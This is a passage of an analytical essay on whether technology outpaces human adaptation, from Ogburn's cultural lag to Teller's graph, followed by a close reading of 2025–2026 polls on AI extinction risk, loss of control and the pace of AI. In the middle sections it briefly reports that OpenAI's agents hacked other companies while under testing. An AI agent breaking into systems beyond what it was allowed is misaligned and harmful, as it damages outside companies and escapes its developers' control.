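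Ogburn's own evidence also shows that the machines did not determine how long the lag lasted. Germany and Austria had similar machines but passed compensation laws in the 1880s, about thirty years before most American states. Much of the American delay was political and legal. Courts struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York.

Ogburn expected lags to accumulate. Inventors combine existing things, so the more a society has, the more new combinations become possible. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* describes the resulting growth as tending to be exponential. Ogburn thought that if adjustment stayed slow, the backlog might become so large that people would clear it all at once in a revolution, though he declined to make a definite prediction.

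### From slow institutions to overwhelmed people

In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler argued that people can respond to change only so fast, and that faster change leaves them disoriented and less able to act rationally. He compared this to culture shock, except that people whose own society has changed cannot go home to the culture they knew, as a traveller can.

Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each to show how much change had sped up. People spent 650 of those lifetimes in caves. Large numbers of people saw print only in the last six, no one used an electric motor until the last two, and most everyday goods date from the 800th. This is good evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show that people are failing to cope. Some of his other figures suggest the opposite. Farming employed under 6% of working Americans by 1970, and white-collar workers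 had outnumbered blue-collar workers outside farming since about 1956. Toffler presents these changes as signs of upheaval, but they also show that the country adapted a great deal, since so many farmers' grandchildren work in offices.

Toffler acknowledged that the theory was speculative. He noted that future shock appeared in no medical index, and asked readers to imagine a "probably" before every "will". His later vocabulary was closer to Ogburn's. Fortune's *Accelerating to the future* (2013) reports that the Tofflers used "desynchronization" to describe businesses and families changing much faster than education, politics and law. Ogburn, though, had listed the family among the parts of society that lag.

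In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that even quick and competent institutions might respond too late. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it and changing it is expensive. He cites, for example, an Edwardian royal commission that thought the motor car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Faster lawmaking would only have produced a law about dust sooner. Collingridge therefore recommended choosing technologies whose problems people can detect and correct cheaply.

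The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that technological progress accelerates because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, a critical article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, quotes his 2001 claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He therefore expected the twenty-first century to contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If the first decade brings ten years of progress and each later decade brings twice as much as the one before, the total is 10,230 years. Reaching 20,000 requires counting each decade at the rate it attains by its end. A bigger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress, so nobody can check either total.

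In 2011 Gary Marchant, an American law professor, named the legal version the "pacing problem" and gave two causes for it. The first is that lawmakers write many statutes as if technology will stay as it is. An American law of 1986, for instance, gave weaker protection to emails more than 180 days old, at a time when people rarely left messages on a server for that long. The second is that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to revise statutes, so the gap between law and technology could widen even if technology advanced at a constant speed.

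The technology analyst Azeem Azhar calls the difference between technological change and regulators' capacity an "exponential gap". In Tech Brew's *Tech is improving at an exponential rate*, an interview about his 2021 book *The Exponential Age*, he attributes the exponential change to Wright's Law. In the law's usual form, the cost of making something falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles, because the makers learn by doing. If the saving is 20%, ten doublings cut the cost to about 11% of the original. Azhar points out that chips would not have become faster if everyone had gone on strike for two years. Improvement therefore depends partly on how much people make and buy, so it is odd to picture technology as running ahead of people on its own.

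The interviewer suggested that rules can either restrict a technology or lag behind it. American aviation rules may hold back drone delivery, for example, while AI faces relatively few laws. Azhar agreed that regulators often move slowly, but he also blamed lobbying and fifty years of political attacks on the public sector. As with the American courts in Ogburn's case, people could change these causes without slowing any technology.

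### Teller's two curves

The best-known graph of the claim that technology outruns human adaptation comes from Astro Teller, the head of Google's research laboratory X. He drew it for the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who printed it in *Thank You for Being Late* (2016). The graph plots the rate of change against time. The line for human adaptability rises slowly and steadily. The curve for technology starts below that line, steepens, crosses it and keeps climbing. A label marks the present just after the crossing.

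Friedman inferred from the crossing of the two lines that technological change now exceeds the average rate at which most people can absorb it. *Accelerating changes in education* (2017), a blog post that quotes this passage, also gives his example of ride-sharing. He expected self-driving cars to make the rules for companies like Uber obsolete before governments had worked them out. He and Teller proposed making the line for human adaptability steeper by "learning faster and governing smarter". WorkingNation's *Thomas Friedman* quotes this phrase and gives Friedman's example of AT&T, which pays for its workers to take online courses in their own time.

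The graph has no defined units, so the date when its curves cross has no meaning until both curves measure the same thing. Suppose technology stands at 1 in 1970 and doubles every two years, while adaptability stays at 100. The curves cross in 1983. Measuring technology in a unit 32 times as large lowers every point on its curve to a thirty-second of its height and moves the crossing to 1993, although the technology itself hasn't changed. With a large enough unit, the crossing would still be in the future.

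Teller assumed that technology grows exponentially and adaptation grows in a straight line. If both assumptions hold, technology must eventually overtake adaptation, whatever units are used to measure them. But workmen's compensation did not spread in a straight line. Very little happened for decades, and then forty states adopted it in about ten years.

Teller could answer that the drawing was only an illustration. In the book he also compares technological change and adaptation in years, a unit that applies to both. He suggests that society needs ten to fifteen years to understand a new technology and write rules for it, while a technology may now come and go in five to seven. Researchers could test this by dating inventions and the laws that followed them, but Teller's figures are only his impressions.

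Friedman gave a different account of the gap in a talk, Carnegie Council's *Thank You for Being Late* (2017). He described 2007 as a possible turning point comparable to the printing press, because the iPhone, the Kindle, Airbnb and much else appeared in or around that year. He said the political reforms and new regulations that should have followed "completely froze" because of the 2008 financial crisis. On this account, people fell behind because the crisis interrupted their response, not necessarily because technology had passed a natural limit on human adaptability.

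### A law that takes two years to write

Calculating how much some measure of capability grows while lawmakers write a law gives a clearer comparison of the two speeds. If the measure doubles every *d* months and the law takes *L* months to write, the measure grows by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*. Over the 24 months it might take to write a law, a measure that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold (six doublings), and one that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold (about 3.4 doublings).

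| Time to write the law | Change if the measure doubles every 4 months | Change if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8-fold | about 3-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | about 11-fold |
| 48 months | 4,096-fold | about 116-fold |

Both doubling times lie in the range that researchers have reported for AI systems' time horizons, which a later section covers. The result depends heavily on which doubling time is used and on how long the process takes. Halving the time it takes to write a law reduces the change to its square root, from 64-fold to 8-fold. So the pacing problem is real to some extent even if Teller's graph is useless, because the systems in use when lawmakers finish may be quite different from the ones they had in mind when they started.

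But a 64-fold increase in the length of tasks a system can complete does not bring 64 times as much social change. Suppose that half of all tasks in an office take a skilled person less than an hour, and another 45% take between one hour and 64 hours, or eight working days. If the system goes from one-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks, the share within its range rises from 50% to 95%, which is less than double. Even that overstates the effect, since a time horizon usually refers to a 50% success rate, and an employer who has to check every result may prefer to leave the work with a person.

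ITIF similarly argues that a computer that runs twice as fast as the old one is better but not twice as valuable, because it mostly does the same things a little sooner. Friedman's own example of exponential growth illustrates this. In his talk, he repeated a calculation by Intel's engineers that a 1971 Volkswagen Beetle would go 300,000 miles an hour if it had improved as fast as microchips. The car's usefulness would not increase in proportion to its speed, because its driver would still have to stop at traffic lights.

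When the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles, the effect can also more than double. If breaking into a company's network takes 40 hours of skilled work, an increase from one hour to 32 changes little for that company, but the next doubling, to 64, may change a great deal. A society can therefore go through several doublings with no visible consequences before one has serious consequences.

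How quickly a law goes out of date also depends on what it regulates. Workmen's compensation pays according to the injury, so it continued to apply when factories bought machines nobody had imagined in 1915. A law against fraud also covers fraud committed with a chatbot. A rule that applies only to systems above a fixed technical threshold goes out of date much faster, because engineers may soon achieve the same capability below that threshold.

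### Has every generation said this?

When Friedman's book came out, Matt Taibbi made fun of the graph in *Rolling Stone*, and Matt Novak mocked it the same day in Gizmodo's *I Swear to God This Is a Real Graph* (2016). Novak complained that the graph doesn't define technology, its rate of change, or human adaptability. He also repeated Taibbi's joke that the second version, with the improved line, would require time travel. The blog post *The Holidays Have Come Early!* quotes Taibbi's review at length, including his complaint that Friedman had been announcing the same thing for nearly two decades. Those who make the claim should answer that complaint, because if people passed their limit around 2000, the damage ought to have been easy to see by 2016.

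The complaint about definitions is a valid objection to the drawing, but it doesn't refute the claim. Novak went further and argued that technology isn't moving too fast. He noted that the share of American homes with a television rose from 8% in 1950 to 59% in 1954, and that the share with a refrigerator rose from 8% to about 44% during the 1930s. The blog post *Thomas Friedman blogging III* (2016) praises Novak's article but doesn't accept all of it. Television sales measure adoption, and people can buy something quickly without adjusting to it well. Novak also found nothing in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to suggest that technology had moved too quickly for people to adapt, but Ogburn's estimate of 300,000 deaths at work comes from that period.

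The think tank ITIF made a more careful case in 2019. It set a passage from Toffler beside one from 2014 by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and noted how alike they sound. Henry Adams, an American historian, had felt much the same in front of an electric dynamo in 1900. ITIF suggests that claims of unprecedented change attract attention, and that people notice the few things around them that change quickly and ignore the rest.

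This doesn't quite prove that any of them were wrong, because if change kept accelerating, every generation could truthfully say that its pace was unprecedented. The argument therefore depends on evidence that change hasn't accelerated, and ITIF supplies some. The number of registered motor vehicles in the United States rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926, doubling roughly every 27 months, which is close to the doubling rate for microchips. Productivity growth in America and Europe was very low when the article appeared, and doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. strategy+business also denies that recent inventions mean faster change than in earlier eras, and the book *Future Hype* uses examples from thousands of years of history to argue that technological change is nothing new.

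These comparisons are strong evidence against Toffler and Friedman, but weaker evidence against people worried about AI in 2026, because the figures predate today's systems. The car is also a less reassuring precedent than ITIF suggests. Americans adapted to cars, but the federal government didn't require seat belts in new ones until 1968, so an economy can benefit from a technology for decades before the people it injures get a fairly simple protection.

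### Electric motors and "AI as Normal Technology"

Other critics of this argument accept that capability may grow quickly but deny that society has to keep up. Their usual example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half about two decades later.

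The delay came from the buildings and the way people worked in them. A steam engine drove long shafts through the factory, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. At first, many owners replaced only the engine and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Few owners wanted to do that while their old factories were still usable.

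ITIF uses electricity as an example of fast change because American utilities increased their output from 2 billion kilowatt hours in 1902 to 69 billion in 1926. That growth was fast, doubling output about every five years from a very small base, but most factories still took a generation to change. Anyone judging by output alone would have expected them to change much sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI's large effects will take decades, partly because people in areas such as medicine have good reasons to be careful. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Their view nearly reverses the pace claim. Ogburn thought slow adaptation left people exposed to new machines, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it slows the machines'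 effects on society. For example, a hospital that can't work out how to use a diagnostic system safely usually won't use it.

Slow institutions are best at delaying a technology when whoever adopts it also bears the burden of adapting to it. Often the burden falls on someone else, as in Ogburn's example, where factory owners bought the machines and workers had the accidents. In such cases adoption can run well ahead of adaptation, and slow institutions don't protect the people affected.

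Events in July 2026 raised a harder problem for the essay. OpenAI's agents hacked companies while the system was still being tested, and the companies were harmed whether or not they had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor have the reasonable reply that running an agent with a route to the internet is already a form of deployment. Their essay recommends ordinary precautions for deployment, such as monitoring systems and giving them only the access they need. But that reply implies that the relevant adaptation has to happen inside the laboratory.

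The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" that month relied on a premise about automated AI research that conflicts with the essay, although they were not replying to it. If they are right, a company could develop the technology, use it first and benefit most from it. The company could use the technology in its next product without waiting for hospitals, schools or factories to reorganise. Everyone outside the company would still adopt the results at their own speed.

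## Surveys of the public: fear of takeover and the feeling that change is too fast

Friedman and Teller drew the limit of human adaptability without asking people whether they had reached it. Pollsters have since asked many thousands of people, most of them American, about the pace of AI and the danger of it ending in catastrophe. They asked several of the most direct questions in September and October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development.

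### A third of Americans or three-quarters?

Quinnipiac University's 73% combines the 38% of adults who were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. About ten days earlier, the firm Public First, polling for *Politico*, asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% answered "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. In October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults about the risks of AI's growth, and only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to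 The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

The headline figures of 73%, 63% and 33% differ widely, but most of the difference disappears if one compares only the most worried answers. Quinnipiac found 38% who were very concerned, Public First found 37% who thought the risk significant or almost certain, and Ipsos found 33% who thought it high. These answers aren't equivalent, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Still, a third of American adults or slightly more seem to take the danger very seriously, and another quarter to a third seem uneasy about it. The headline figure depends mainly on whether the pollster counts the uneasy group.

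People can also be concerned about something without believing it will happen. Parents can be very concerned about a disease that their child has a one in a thousand chance of catching, because the loss would be so great. Quinnipiac's respondents may have reasoned the same way about extinction, so we can't tell from their answers how likely they thought it was. Public First did ask about the size of the risk, and about one adult in six chose "almost certain". Some may have meant it literally, while others may have picked the strongest answer to show how much they disliked AI.

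Two polls from 2025 used different wording for the danger. Verasight, an American polling company, found that 69% of respondents were concerned about AI dominating humans. A Yahoo/YouGov poll late in the year asked people how likely they thought various predictions were to come true, according to Android Central.

| Pollster | Date and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 2025 | AI dominating humans | 69% concerned |
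| Yahoo/YouGov, in Android Central | Late 2025 | AI becoming so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it | 63% somewhat or very likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov, in Android Central | Late 2025 | AI destroying humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First for *Politico* | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
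| CBS News/YouGov | September 2026 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | A majority worried |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| ABC/*Post*/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026, 2,545 adults | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% see a high risk |

Hardly any of these questions describe a takeover. A respondent who expected humanity to survive under the rule of machines might truthfully see little risk of extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, someone who expected terrorists to wipe out humanity with an AI-designed virus would count as worried, even though machines would not have taken over. Verasight's wording ("dominating") and YouGov's statement about control come closer, and both drew more agreement than YouGov's statement about destruction.

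In the October Ipsos poll, 62% also saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, almost twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Among adults under 50, it was 67%. This risk resembles passive loss of control, though respondents may have been thinking of a student who can't write an essay without a chatbot rather than humanity giving up its government. Either way, it is a fear about dependence, much like Butler's in 1863.

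### People with AI, or AI alone

Quinnipiac made people choose between the danger from humans using AI and the danger from AI agents acting alone. The 33% who chose the agents may not be the only ones who worry about them, because people who feared both could pick only one.

CBS News and YouGov evidently let people answer about each danger separately, because a majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and a larger majority worried about the danger from humans. A question that allowed each person only one answer couldn't have produced both majorities. The CBS result is therefore the one to use for estimating how common the fear of AI acting alone is.

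Support for a pause in AI development also differed between surveys that offered different options. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. A year later, Public First asked people whether AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or whether it should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down.

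Support for a halt therefore falls from nearly two-thirds to under a third as the alternatives become more attractive. The two lower figures are more recent, but timing probably doesn't explain the drop, since Americans are unlikely to have become keener on AI development during a year in which AI agents hacked companies. Many people who back a pause when it is the only option offered probably want some kind of caution and would accept a slowdown. In the institute's own poll, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If the same people answered that question and the one about a pause, more than a third must have supported both developing advanced AI slowly and not developing it for now.

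*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports an even more lopsided result from a Fox News poll. Eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage AI's potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Each option combined a pace with a reason, so voters could reject the second because they disliked rapid development, thought talk of a race with China was exaggerated, or both. Neither option fitted voters who wanted speed for the sake of medicine.

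### Too stupid to surpass us and too clever to control

Two results of the Yahoo/YouGov poll seem to contradict each other. Of the respondents, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep getting better without ever becoming more intelligent than people, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. The two shares add up to 124%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 24% and at most 61% of them called both statements likely.

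A person could consistently hold both views. People fail to control many things less intelligent than they are, such as viruses, although the statement gives AI's intellect as the reason for losing control. "Somewhat likely" is also a weak phrase. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that AI will surpass us could call both outcomes somewhat likely.

A less charitable explanation is that many people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, especially on a subject they haven't thought much about. The results fit this rather well. YouGov's other statements were that AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can (64%), that it will help to solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change (60%), and that it will destroy humanity (53%). All five results lie within eleven points of each other, even though the statements predict very different futures. If people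 had firm expectations about AI, their level of agreement ought to vary more from one statement to the next.

The 53% is therefore a poor estimate of how many Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. Less than a year later, and after much worse news about AI, Public First and Ipsos got 37% and 33% for their strongest answers about the same danger. The most likely reason for the lower figures is that both polls gave people a scale of risk instead of a statement to accept or reject.

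What people read just before a question can also affect their answers. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. They began by explaining what AI is, and told respondents that some AI technologies work unsupervised and can take over many tasks from people. That description is reasonable, but every respondent had just read about unsupervised machines when they rated the risks.

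In that survey, 48.6% put AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories, while 40.3% did so for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Some of this eight-point difference may come from the scales' labels rather than from people fearing generative AI less. As the report prints them, the top two categories were "mostly risky" and "very risky" for AI, but "very risky" and "extremely risky" for generative AI, and "mostly risky" is easier to agree to.

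Eom and colleagues also asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Of their respondents, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat, a third disagreed and a quarter took neither side. At about the same time, 63% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to slip out of human control. These beliefs are compatible, since the first is about present systems and the second is about the future, and together they suggest that much of the public fear in late 2025 was of machines that people did not think existed yet.

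### What people fear first

Asking people about extinction reminds them of it. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, avoided this in 2025 by asking adults who had rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words. Their most common concern was that AI would weaken human skills and connections between people. Many of them might still have said they were worried about human survival if asked directly, even though it wasn't the first thing they thought of.

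Extinction also came last among the five risks that ABC News published from the October poll. More than twice as many people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), and almost twice as many saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs (65%). A smaller majority (54%) saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. The order doesn't show that people care least about extinction, because it is sensible to think the worst outcome is less likely than the milder ones.

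Since 2014, Chapman University in California has asked Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things. In 2026, two fears about AI entered the top ten. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that 51.9% of more than 1,200 respondents feared AI harming the political process, the third most common fear, and 49.7% feared it hurting the economy. Corrupt government officials came first, as usual, at 61.1%. The survey's margin of error is 3.79 points, which is too large to reliably separate the third fear from the tenth.

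Chapman first asked about AI in 2026, according to Popular Science, so its survey can't show whether AI is rising in the ranks until Chapman asks again. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) nevertheless treats the result as evidence of a rise. The other AI fears that Marketplace lists, all in or near the top 25, concern the environment, work and personal relationships. Neither report mentions a fear of takeover, perhaps only because Chapman didn't ask about one.

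The same person can have several of these fears at once. After an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reporters spoke to a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His main worry was self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that he also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to that. If a pollster had asked him about human survival, his answer might well have been recorded as fear of a robot takeover, even though he expected to lose his job.

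Fear is also less common than concern. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose as many words as they liked. While 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", only 23% chose "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful". The survey took place before the summer's incidents, so the share choosing "scared" may have risen since.

### "Robot" and "AI"

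The polls of autumn 2026 asked about AI, so their results don't separate respondents who pictured a metal soldier from those who pictured a computer program. Older European surveys did ask about robots. In the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular survey of its citizens, 70% had a positive view of robots in 2012 and 64% in 2014. In 2017 the question changed to "robots and artificial intelligence", and 61% were positive.

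The figures suggest a slow loss of enthusiasm, but the question's wording changed for the last survey, so we can't tell how much of the final drop reflects a change in opinion. The interviewers had also described a robot as a machine that helps people with everyday tasks, such as a cleaner or a co-worker on the factory floor. The high approval is therefore evidence of attitudes to useful machines, and little evidence of how Europeans would have answered a question about a robot revolt.

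These results differ from the ABC poll, in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, in continent, decade and question as well as in the use of "robot" rather than "AI", so the comparison doesn't show that people like robots and dislike AI. A fair test would give half of a sample the word "robot" and the other half "AI" in otherwise identical questions. The British survey by Cave and colleagues doesn't provide that test either, because its sentence about an uprising referred to computers.

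Americans seem to rate AI higher at language than at physical tasks. In the spring, YouGov asked them to compare AI with professionals at 22 tasks. For translating languages, 47% thought AI was better and 19% thought it was worse. For driving cars, 14% thought it was better and 54% worse, and for surgery, 14% thought it was better and 48% worse.

YouGov then asked about the same tasks a decade from now, and the answers barely changed. The share who expected AI to beat professional translators was 45%, two points lower than the share who thought it already did. The share for driving rose from 14% to 22%, and no task rose by more than nine points. This is strange, since the population largely thinks AI is advancing too quickly. Perhaps people who find the present alarming don't extrapolate from it, or perhaps many gave much the same answers to both questions without much thought. Either way,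 a typical respondent did not seem to expect AI to outdo humans at everything soon.

Fear of AI also varies a great deal between countries, so American results don't describe the world. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. The median across countries was 34%. South Koreans have heard of AI and use a great many robots in their factories, so living among such machines probably doesn't produce the fear by itself.

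### Repeated questions

To find out whether fear has grown, pollsters have to repeat the same question in the same way. Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and 2023 whether they worried that machines with artificial intelligence could one day threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% to 55%. The further rise from there to Quinnipiac's 73% might come from the wording, because Quinnipiac asked about being "concerned" rather than worried and about "AI systems" rather than machines.

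Pew's question about AI in daily life covers more years. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, the first full year ChatGPT was available, and then was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The jump fits better with when most people first heard about or tried a chatbot than with growth in AI's abilities. AI systems improved enormously after 2023, but concern did not keep rising.

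Opinion shifted in other surveys after 2025. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 15% to 9%, so some of the new critics may previously have been undecided.

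The summer's incidents don't seem to have changed the public's overall opinion of AI much. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. That question could have missed a rise in the fear of extinction, because a person may become afraid of rogue agents and still find chatbots useful day to day.

A stable percentage can hide many individual changes of opinion. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports interviews with the same 1,241 people in late winter and early summer. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States went from 42% to 40%, well within the margin of error, but the correlation between each person's first and second answers was only 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else, and 0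 would mean that the first answer was no guide to the second. People's reports of how often they used AI were hardly more consistent, at 0.66, even though they were describing something they could remember. Opinions about AI therefore persist to some extent over four months, but many people would answer differently if asked again.

Opinion moved fast on new data centres in people's own area, with opposition rising from 49% to 61% between the two rounds. This suggests that people can change their minds within months when AI involves construction near their homes.

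### Who worries most

Fear of extinction now differs by party. In the October ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of it, compared with 24% of Republicans. The gap was smaller in Public First's poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A year earlier, Eom and colleagues had found almost no difference between the parties over AI's risk to society (48.7% against 47.0%). Trump has since called warnings about AI a hoax, which may have changed some Republicans' views, but the three surveys' questions differ too much to prove it.

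The people who use AI most worry about it least. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Marketplace's reporter found the same pattern in the Chapman data but acknowledged that he didn't know whether familiarity creates trust or enthusiasts use AI more. It isn't possible to determine which from a survey taken at a single point in time.

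People can distrust AI companies without dismissing their warnings. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. But according to Public First, about half of Americans thought that industry leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

### Is AI moving too fast?

On pace, the polls agree with each other unusually well.

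| Pollster | What people judged | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, early 2026, registered voters | The use of AI in the United States | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| *Economist*/YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | AI's advancement | 71% | Not reported | 2% |
| *Economist*/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI's advancement | 59–71%, by party | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI's development | 64% | 27% | 8% |

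The first row comes from Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, the next two from YouGov (2026) and the last from Fortune. The feeling that change is too fast was common before the summer's incidents and no more common after them. It also predates 2026. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a May 2025 Harris poll in which a majority of every generation favoured slower AI, from 63% of millennials to 91% of baby boomers.

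The results for young people are less consistent. In the Harris poll and the Fox News poll, older people were the most likely to want a slower pace. By October 2026, the AP and NORC found more concern among adults under 30 than among those over 60. Young adults' views may really have changed, since Gallup found that they became less positive about AI in 2026. But Fox asked about the use of AI and the AP about its development, and a student who uses a chatbot every day could still think AI is being developed recklessly.

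People who say AI is developing "too fast" may mean too fast for the law, the job market, safety research, or just their own taste. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* cites the May poll, in which 51% thought AI was evolving faster than they had expected. Quinnipiac University had found a slight majority for the same view in March. Since 71% in the May poll said "too quickly", at least 20% must have thought AI was too fast without being surprised by its speed, so their complaint is a judgement about what is safe or desirable.

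These questions cover only half of the pace claim, because they leave out whether people can adapt. The polls' questions about regulation come closest to covering that. In the October ABC poll, two-thirds of Americans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. This is evidence that people see a gap between technology and the law, though they might say the same about a technology that wasn't changing if Congress had failed to regulate it. About eight in ten told the AP that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they may not think that control is in danger.

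### Does science make life change too fast?

The results are quite different for a much older question, which asks whether people agree that science makes life "change too fast". The National Science Foundation, the American government agency that funds research, has tracked the answers for decades. In its first survey, 53% agreed. That fell to 33% by 2004 and was back to 51% in 2016. NORC's own comparison shows 41% agreeing in 1998 and 29% in 2025.

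The trend depends on which years are compared. From 2004 to 2016, agreement rose by 18 points, which fits the argument of Friedman's book, published at the end of that period. But agreement hardly changed from the first survey to 2016, and it fell by 12 points from 1998 to 2025. None of this looks like the smooth curve in Teller's drawing, where the gap between technology and people keeps growing.

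Some of the change may come from how the surveys were conducted. The 2004 figure comes from telephone interviews, while the 2016 figure comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running NORC study then conducted mostly face to face. Many American surveys have since moved online. People agree with statements somewhat more readily when an interviewer reads them aloud, so switching to web forms can lower agreement even if nobody has changed their mind. Before treating the numbers as a trend, readers should at least check that the pollsters used the same wording, offered the same answers and reached people in the same way. For example, fewer people choose "agree" when "don't know" is an option.

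None of that easily explains why 29% said in 2025 that science makes life change too fast, while 64% said in October 2026 that AI was developing too fast. People's tendency to agree with statements would raise the 29%, so the gap might be even larger without it. The roughly eighteen months between the surveys don't explain the gap either, because the Harris poll had already found large majorities in favor of slower AI development in May 2025.

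Part of the answer must be that the public distinguishes science from AI. "Science" brings to mind vaccines and telescopes as well as chatbots, and someone can welcome faster cancer research and still want OpenAI to slow down. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected AI itself to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 12% expected it to have a positive effect on jobs.

The other part, which seems at least as important, is that the older question is about how people live. AI may be developing too fast without having changed anyone's daily life much. In YouGov's spring poll, 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Eom and colleagues found the same pattern with risk, as twice as many people rated it high for society (48.6%) as for themselves (24.1%). In the October ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad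 for them personally.

Most Americans in 2025 did not report struggling to absorb changes in science, which fits poorly with Toffler and Friedman's view that ordinary people were already struggling to absorb the changes around them. Americans may have adapted better than Friedman feared, or they may not have had to adapt yet, since they mostly expect the things that worry them about AI to happen to other people or later on.

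## Experiments on what raises and lowers fear of robots and AI

Heavy users of AI worry about it less than people who don't use it, but Annenberg's survey couldn't show whether using AI reduces worry or whether less worried people use it more. Experiments are better at identifying causes. Researchers split participants into groups at random, show each group something different and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups similar beforehand, so a large enough difference in their answers probably comes from what they saw.

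The treatments in these experiments are usually mild. In most of them, people watched a short video, looked at pictures or read some text, and answered questions soon afterwards. Their answers record first reactions, which may fade within a day and do not show how dangerous a robot is.

### Realistic threat and identity threat

Psychologists who study hostility between ethnic or national groups distinguish two kinds of threat that people may fear from outsiders. A realistic threat is a threat to safety, jobs or resources, and an identity threat is a threat to whatever makes the group feel distinct. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) applied this distinction to robots in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*. They asked people to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with five statements about each kind of threat, such as that robots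 endanger human safety in the long run (realistic) and that advances in robotics threaten human uniqueness (identity).

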